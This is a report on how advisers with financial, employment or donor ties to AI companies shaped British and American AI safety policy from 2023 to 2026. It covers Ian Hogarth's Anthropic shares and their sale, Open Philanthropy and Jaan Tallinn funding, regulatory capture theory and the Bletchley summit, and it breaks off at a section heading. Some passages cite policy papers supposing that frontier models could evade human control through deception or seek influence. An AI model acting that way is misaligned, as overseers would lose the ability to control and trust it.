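# Industry-linked advisers and government policy on AI safety and existential risk

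## Advisers, AI companies and existential risk: the background

Since 2023, governments in Europe and North America have taken advice on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and what to do about it. Much of that advice has come from people with ties to the companies that build it. Some of these advisers owned shares in an AI company or had worked for one. Others were paid by a nonprofit whose main donor had invested in an AI company, or went to work for a developer after leaving government.

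Governments could hardly have avoided industry-linked advisers altogether. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that only a small number of firms build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Even the researchers who build these systems do not fully understand how they work. A minister who wants to know what the next model will be able to do has few people to ask who have never worked for a developer or taken money from someone who funds one. Regulators faced this difficulty before AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's point that agencies lack the expertise to regulate emerging technologies alone, so they turn to experts in the industry they regulate.

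Industry-linked advisers are people or bodies that advise a government and have a financial, employment, funding or close personal tie to AI companies. Critics say these advisers persuaded governments to treat extinction as a policy problem, and that the resulting policies suited the companies. Defenders say the advisers saw a real danger early and often asked for rules that the companies disliked. However, some advisers with a stake in AI companies argued to governments that fears of extinction were overblown and that regulation would do more harm than good.

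### How the idea of existential risk reached the companies

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes outcomes with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study it. The central fear about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give them the right goals, and then be unable to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, later took up this problem.

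For years only a small group of people worried about existential risk from AI, and it included several founders of AI companies. Shane Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis before 2010, when he co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости, reports that in 2011 Tallinn put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in double digits. He also helped to found and fund two bodies that study such risks, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

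Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, supplied more money and many of the recruits. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk from AI. Its largest donors in this field are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a grant-maker they set up with Holden Karnofsky.

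In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a nonprofit at the time, founded in 2015. The grant notice, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), stressed that the money bought no equity. Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board, where he was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this close involvement. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. The size of a later grant was consistent with that reasoning. Seven months afterwards, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million, also over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

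The OpenAI notice ended by disclosing that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, though personal conflicts also played a part, as former employees told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, as did much of the money. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic,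 Raise $124 Million*. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a major effective altruist donor, led the next round. Anthropic lists Tallinn as an investor in that round too. Fortune (2025) reported that after FTX collapsed, its $500 million stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021 and now works at Anthropic.

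These early stakes became very valuable. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 and closed its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put Tallinn's fortune at €15.5 billion, up from an estimate of €10.3 billion a few months before. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in part in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, which presumably still gains when the shares rise. Moskovitz himself says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, and by the time of the listing some prominent safety researchers had broken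 with the company.

### Five kinds of tie

An adviser can be linked to an AI company in five ways, and some advisers have had several of these ties at once.

- Shares: Cédric O, a former French digital minister, owned part of the AI developer Mistral while he sat on the French government's committee on generative AI.
- Past or present employment: Paul Christiano, by then a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI testing institute in 2024.
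- Salary or grants from a donor with a stake in a company: Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House on a salary from Georgetown University, where Open Philanthropy funded his research centre, as Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) sets out.
- Later employment: Matt Clifford advised Downing Street on AI and afterwards went to Anthropic.
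- Shared outlook: many of the independent organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who see the world much as Anthropic's own staff do, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Registers, contracts and grant databases can document money and jobs but not a shared outlook, which a person may hold simply because they found the arguments convincing.

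### Conflicts of interest and capture

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway how someone carries out a public duty, or that a reasonable onlooker might suspect of doing so. Having one is not an offence, and an adviser with a serious conflict may still give excellent advice. Regulatory capture is a much more serious charge, because it means someone has steered public policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it governs.

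In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that Dickinson quotes. He reasoned that the state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, above all keep out new competitors. A firm that stands to gain a lot from a rule will work for it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who barely notice. On this view, a company's request for regulation does not prove that it is acting in the public interest. A licence requirement for training large models, for example, might cost an established developer little but put a start-up out of business.

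Stigler's theory makes capture very easy to allege, because almost any rule pleases some firm. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to raise the standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection of studies by various scholars. They define capture as a consistent or repeated diversion of regulation towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Whoever alleges it has to do three things: state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute; show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted; and show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Neither a meeting with ministers nor a rule that happens to help a large company would be enough to show capture.

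Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence has damaged a rule that still does some good. They point out that an industry can also capture its regulator to weaken rules, which is easy to overlook in Stigler's work because he emphasizes barriers to entry. Both aims matter in AI, where critics accuse companies of wanting strict rules that shut out rivals and also of wanting no rules.

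The first of their requirements is unusually hard to meet here. Strict licensing protects the biggest AI developers, but it could also serve the public if the chance of an AI catastrophe is substantial. If that chance is negligible, licensing mostly benefits those developers. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether capture has happened, even when they agree on who met, who was paid and what the rules say.

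In the same volume, James Kwak described cultural capture, which works without payment or pressure. Kwak, whose subject was financial regulation before the 2008 crash, argued that regulators lean towards the views of people they regard as their own kind, people whose standing they admire, and people they know socially. The theory is hard to apply because captured regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public, and from outside they look much like officials who have weighed the arguments and agreed. It is harder still to apply to AI, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about dangerous AI before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, whereas Kwak's bank regulators absorbed the outlook of an existing industry. An adviser and a company founder who share a belief may both have taken it from that earlier writing, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that one influenced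 the other.

### What the rules on conflicts can catch

Governments mostly start by having officials disclose their holdings, outside jobs and sometimes those of their families, so that superiors or the public can spot a problem. These disclosures cover only what the form requires, and they have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Private funders need not publish such details. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its relationship disclosures by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and took most of the old ones down. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason.

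Divestment, the sale of a conflicting holding, goes further by ending the financial interest in it. But shares in a private start-up can be hard to sell, and a sale does not address conflicts arising from old friendships or the hope of a future job. An official who keeps the asset can instead recuse, or stand aside from decisions that affect it. A US criminal statute bars executive branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a firm with which they are negotiating a job. Broad policy affecting a large and diverse group generally does not count as a "particular matter", so an adviser might have to stay out of decisions on a contract with one AI company but still be allowed to help write the national AI strategy.

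US law also allows waivers, which let people take part lawfully while keeping a conflicting interest. The appointing official can grant one after judging that the interest is too small to affect the person's work. For members of advisory committees, the test is whether the government's need for their expertise outweighs the conflict.

Waiting periods deal with the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. Senior US officials generally may not lobby their old department for a year, and Britain's rules can delay a new job or forbid lobbying for up to two years. These restrictions mainly cover contact with former colleagues. They do much less about advice a former official gives inside the company, and nothing about decisions an official made in office with a later job in mind.

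Almost none of this covers ties that run through a donor, as Buchanan's case shows. He held his first White House post on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets people from universities and nonprofits take temporary federal jobs, usually while their employer keeps paying them. Georgetown paid him and the government reimbursed it. His research centre there had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding, according to the Washington Examiner. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic at around the time Buchanan entered government. US conflict law looks at an official's own assets and his employer's interests, and a donor's shares are only remotely connected to Georgetown's interests. On that tie alone, Buchanan had no stock to sell and no company to recuse himself from. He says that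 he complied scrupulously with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, which can be true even with the tie. Nor does the tie show that Moskovitz influenced anything, since donors often give to people who already agree with them.

Outside government, nonprofits set their own rules on accepting money from the AI industry. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large developers, and several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The issue will probably become more important. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes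 to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The early measures often set requirements for AI models above some threshold. Ball's examples are the US executive order of 2023, the EU's AI Act and a Californian bill, SB 1047. Of these, only the AI Act is in force.

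| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority |
| June 2023 | Britain names the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, the later UK AI Security Institute |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
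| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act after France, Germany and Italy resist binding rules for general-purpose models |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's order; an international panel of scientists publishes the first full International AI Safety Report |
| February 2025 | France hosts a summit with less emphasis on safety; Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
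| June 2025 | The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply; the UN General Assembly sets up a scientific panel on AI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | The Commerce Department renames CAISI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares |

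## Britain's AI taskforce and the 2023 safety summit

The British government changed its policy on existential risk from AI over about eight months in 2023. The person it chose to lead the work had invested in several AI companies, and many of the experts around him depended on donors who had also invested in such companies.

### From the white paper to Bletchley

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper that left AI mostly to existing regulators and promised a "pro-innovation" approach. The paper mentioned existential risk in a box about a proposed central unit, which would track dangers that no single regulator covered. Ministers listed the threat from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a human can, among the "high impact but low probability" risks for this unit to monitor. So officials already knew the argument about existential risk but planned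 no action beyond monitoring.

That month the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people signed within weeks, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some signatures were fake, and some researchers cited in the letter disagreed with it.

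Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, signed too. On 13 April the Financial Times published his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and could escape human control, perhaps making humanity obsolete or destroying it. He wanted to outlaw attempts to build such a system outside a single high-security site, and to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. He wrote that governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips.

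Also in April, the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was originally meant to give Britain its own AI capability, according to Laurie Clarke's Politico article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (September 2023). The new emphasis on safety came when Hogarth arrived two months later.

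On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), listed disinformation, national security and "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

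Within a week the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the one-sentence statement on extinction, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, including the three who had just met Sunak. The prime minister said he was "looking very carefully" at the question, but his policy had not yet changed. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

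In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as in "a state of panic". On 18 June the government named Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. By early September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would deal only with frontier AI.

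The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, helped prepare it. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* on a British draft of the communiqué, dated 16 October. The draft warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and of AI systems that might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The final version, the Bletchley Declaration, changed "significant" to "serious" but kept "catastrophic". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed it. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety.

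The declaration did not mention extinction and placed no legal duty on anyone. Britain had not passed a law on frontier AI or withdrawn its white paper. The government had changed where it put its money, its new staff and its diplomatic effort, but this was a narrower change than Hogarth had called for in April.

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth disclosed his financial stake in AI in the Financial Times essay. He wrote that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and had launched a venture capital fund, Plural, in 2021. He named two of his personal investments: Anthropic, where he called himself a small shareholder, and Helsing, a European company that develops AI for defence. He said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the AI race but would keep backing start-ups that worked on safety or on narrow uses of AI. His website listed other holdings. Clarke later named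 two more, Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, and the British AI company Faculty.

These interests could have given him opposing incentives. Strict regulation of the kind he proposed would have threatened the value of his Anthropic shares, at least if governments had turned the company into a version of Cern. But a start-up selling safety research or tools stood to gain from the government's £100 million of spending on AI safety. This second conflict of interest was less obvious to the public and probably more direct.

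In June the government addressed both in the notes at the foot of its appointment notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had agreed, among other measures, to sell stakes he personally held in firms that built foundation models or made safety tools for them. Officials were putting these measures in place "with effect from the start of his role". Readers could not tell from the notes which stakes he would sell, by what date, or what would happen to the rest of his shares.

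The Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Hogarth about this on 12 September, at the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that they had worked out which ones fell within the taskforce's scope and agreed what to do about them. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, suggested that the department publish the details for his own protection, and Hogarth welcomed the idea. He named no companies and left it unclear whether the sales were over. He said "in practice, that is what we have done", but moments later gave the commercial handling of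 the sales as a reason for "waiting until it is all done" before publishing.

Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later. In her reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) confirmed that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but she would not release it because it was commercially sensitive. She wrote instead that the department's normal conflict rules applied, that she had been through Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail, and that officials "are putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". The present tense suggests that this work was unfinished four months after his appointment. The committee published the letter on 26 October, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Sunak announced the same day that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. The summit was less than a week away, and the public could confirm that the agreement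 existed but not what it contained.

Members of the House of Lords committee learned more, because they also discussed the matter with Munby in private. In their report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), they found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy, and they praised him for accepting a financial loss. But they criticised the department for giving too little information about the measures and for setting no deadline to confirm that they were complete. For future appointments of this kind they wanted a public statement within six months, which in Hogarth's case would have meant by December 2023.

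The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he took the job. The February 2025 version lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture; Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems; and Stability AI, a British developer of image and language models. Hogarth had sold the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, which the department did not regard as within scope. He had arranged not to gain personally from his shares in Stability AI.

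Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. This probably cost him a great deal, given Anthropic's later value. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and to keep what he learned as chair confidential.

This was a strict arrangement by the standards of divestment and recusal, and stricter than the department had been willing to disclose while people were questioning it. Parts of it still cannot be checked. The register does not give the buyers, sums or dates of the sales. It does not name Helsing and has only a general line about other interests that the department had judged to be outside the taskforce's scope, so a reader cannot tell whether Hogarth sold his stake, kept it, or had already disposed of it. He also remained a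 general partner at Plural, where he stood aside from decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope and gave up any direct economic interest in them, except for money he held as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

The register is also relevant to the hearing of September 2023. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, was another witness that afternoon and "particularly" welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Nothing in the exchange suggests a favour. Brooks mostly argued that the government should focus less on frontier models and more on open ones, while Hogarth warned that open models were hard to withdraw once released. But a published list would have let the committee and the public judge the coincidence for themselves at the time.

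### Who paid the people around the taskforce

Hogarth told the committee that when he arrived, the department had one person with a research background in machine learning, who had left his doctorate to advise the technology secretary. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten experienced AI researchers, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in industry. It also signed up outside organisations to help test models. Clarke found that three of the first four had received money from donors linked to effective altruism, and that think tanks advising the government had received similar funding.

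| Organisation | Role in British policy, 2023 | Funding Clarke reported |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Taskforce partner; organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, its main funder |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Taskforce partner; tested models for dangerous abilities | Its parent, the Alignment Research Center, received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, which it promised to return |
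| Collective Intelligence Project | Taskforce partner; worked on ways of governing new technology | Started with a grant that originated with FTX |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advised officials; was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the department one day a week | Mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Lobbied the government on existential risk | Partly the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

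David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined the taskforce as a researcher, had also received a personal grant of $1 million from Open Philanthropy for work on reducing the risk of extinction from uncontrolled AI. He called himself "EA-adjacent". Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, sat on the taskforce's advisory board while his centre's testing project was one of the taskforce's partners.

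Moskovitz and Tallinn, the donors behind the two largest funders in the table, both owned shares in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares before he could do the job properly, but no comparable rule applied to an organisation whose main donor held far more of them. That does not make ARC Evals a poor choice, since very few groups had tried to test a model for dangerous abilities and the alternative was often to rely on the developer's own tests. Hogarth said he built the taskforce so that companies would not go on "marking their own homework". His partners were independent in that they did not work for the companies, but some of the people behind them had money at stake.

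By contrast, the advisory board members announced in September came mainly from the security services, apart from Christiano, Bengio and Clifford, who was vice-chair according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). They included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* also lists Alex van Someren, a government chief scientific adviser. The one member from outside AI and security was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The presence of so many members with different careers complicates any account of the taskforce as a project of effective altruists.

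### "Frontier AI Regulation" in Downing Street

Staff from think tanks and AI companies had meanwhile jointly written a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

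They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with such models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them before release. Once a model is in wide use, stopping people from misusing it is hard. Copies can also spread quickly, through open release or theft, to people who remove the safeguards. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm from a particular model may therefore act too late.

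The group proposed that experts and officials set safety standards, that developers register and report on their work, and that some authority enforce the standards. It thought industry's own efforts were a good first step but would not be enough. It considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. In the meantime, it said, developers should assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, decide how widely to release each model according to its risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

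Eight of the 24 named authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the developer Cohere. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, and had earlier been a specialist adviser in the Cabinet Office. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while leading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI said this overlap called for "careful attention to conflicts of interest". Jess Whittlestone, another main author, was the head of AI policy whom the Centre for Long-Term Resilience planned to lend to the government. Karnofsky was among those thanked for comments. According to a note on the first page, with so many contributors, the people listed did not necessarily agree with every claim, and no employer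 had endorsed the paper.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience then presented the paper at 10 Downing Street. Clarke's source for this was the centre's own memo, which recorded that the prime minister's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the science department attended. It is the best-documented case in Britain of a proposal from a group that included company staff reaching the prime minister's office, although think tank staff presented it.

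The presentation's effect is harder to tell. Clarke noted that the government afterwards put "frontier" into the taskforce's name and made frontier AI the subject of the summit. By then the word was in wide use, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum that summer. The licensing idea, which could have done the most to protect large developers from competition, did not become British policy. If the paper had an influence, it was much more on which models officials worried about than on what they required of the companies.

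### The critics and their replies

Clarke's article of 14 September brought together most of the complaints about the new policy, along with the replies. Clarke mistakenly called Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI a loan, and wrote that effective altruists broadly want to build superintelligent AI "at all costs", which is hard to reconcile with the calls for a pause that the article also describes. But Clarke quoted people on several sides, and the critics among them disagreed with one another about the most important point.

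Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought the focus on extinction was a "really dangerous distraction" from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and breaches of privacy. A government spokesperson answered that the taskforce and the wider strategy covered AI's benefits as well as its risks, disputed that effective altruism had influenced policy, and said ministers had consulted broadly on the white paper. Hogarth was more candid with the Lords committee. He said national security came first because the danger there seemed urgent, and that other matters would follow, calling this "a sequencing challenge". Anderljung and colleagues had also written that governments should deal urgently with the harms of existing systems. But the taskforce's early appointments and partners were mostly concerned with the most capable models, so Aitken's complaint about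 priorities was largely accurate. Whether those priorities were wrong depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and she and Hogarth disagreed about that.

Aitken also argued that talk of frontier models gave large companies a reason to take part in policy discussions, because only they were building such models. Nobody quoted in the article answered this directly. Hogarth shared her premise but concluded that the state had to hire its own experts, because the companies had nearly all of them.

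Jack Stilgoe, a policy lead at the publicly funded programme Responsible AI, worried that "a narrow range of interests" could capture the taskforce's agenda. He called alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend, "a false solution to an imaginary problem". Baroness Harding raised his first concern more mildly with Hogarth at the Lords hearing. She said that Hogarth's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that it sounded as though he was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience, promised further members and cited Stokes-Lampard as someone who could speak for patients. At the same hearing Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, said he was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, because he had advised it for seven years. He said that Britain's main research funder, which spent about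 £7 billion a year, had just put £30 million into a centre for responsible AI and hardly anyone had noticed.

Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw "a push to place people directly out of existential risk bodies into policymaking positions" and had told colleagues that he had reservations about it. He said that people with deep connections to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not expect others to trust them as fair regulators or scholars. Whittlestone, whose own secondment was pending, said that she shared the concern about companies dominating the debate and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit "to reduce risks of regulatory capture". Her answer did not address Kemp's question about think tanks, which were lending staff to government while drawing most of their money from one or two donors and writing proposals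 with company employees.

The harshest criticism came from Andrea Miotti, head of strategy at Conjecture, who said that the mixing of effective altruists with AI developers had made this part of the movement "very subservient to the AI companies" and called it a "real regulatory capture story". Unlike Aitken and Stilgoe, Miotti took the danger of extinction seriously. He objected that people who should have been fighting the companies had become too friendly with them. He had interests of his own, since Conjecture was a start-up in the same field and Hogarth had invested in it.

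Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that people inspired by effective altruism had been warning about AI since before the current companies existed. He added that many of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded were supporting strong regulation "over objections from industry players". The history of the field confirms his first claim. The second is harder to assess for Britain in 2023, because company employees co-wrote the most prominent regulatory proposal. Those employees may have been more willing to accept rules than their employers were, and the paper's disclaimer allows for that.

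Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted the lobbying had mattered so much. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Groups like his had been petitioning the government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he was not sure they had become better at it.

In October, the campaign group The Citizens added to the criticism. In its investigation *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), it concluded from the members' backgrounds that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce. Those backgrounds are a reason to look closely at the taskforce's decisions, but they are not evidence that anyone had improperly influenced one.

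The Lords committee reached a more general conclusion in its February 2024 report, calling the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Academics and businesses had warned it of this risk, though some of the businesses had opposing interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI start-ups, warned against letting large developers exploit speculative fears to form a "government-protected cartel". The committee also worried about groupthink, which can arise without bad intent. It recommended that officials routinely subject AI policies to outside challenge and measure their effect on competition. The minister, Viscount Camrose, had not offered the committee stronger safeguards. When the government formally responded in May, Stowell complained that it was still doing too little about capture, according to Computer Weekly.

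### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Hogarth remained its chair. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to Stowell during the summit, described the institute as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". At this stage it also studied harms to society, and it invited researchers to apply for grants on subjects such as bias in AI used by transport and emergency services.

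In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth maintained that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". His claim is consistent with what he told the Lords in 2023 about his first priorities, but not with the grants. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said that the government seemed to be giving up on harms it had earlier promised to tackle. Aitken had feared in 2023, under the previous government, that concern about extinction would crowd out bias and discrimination, but Labour's stated reasons for dropping them were security and economic growth.

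*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) also reported that the institute no longer appeared to be working on the danger of AI escaping human control. That seems to have been wrong. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this.

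On the day the institute was renamed, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The deal was not exclusive, and ministers said they would seek similar ones with other leading developers. The agreement gave the government a new interest, as a possible customer of a company whose models its institute was set up to test.

According to the register, Hogarth's last recorded term as chair ran until 9 December 2025. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute, which had only an advisory role, would gain binding regulatory powers. In the government's answer, *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) said the institute focused on the most serious emerging risks from AI, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime and "risks from autonomous systems".

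## Philanthropy-funded advisers in Washington and Biden's AI order

In Britain, donors who owned AI shares mostly funded organisations that worked alongside the government's taskforce, but in Washington, Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of people working inside senators' offices and federal agencies. It also funded RAND, a research organisation whose staff helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, owned part of Anthropic at the time. Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon made much of this public in articles published between October 2023 and February 2024.

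### Horizon's fellows in Congress and the agencies

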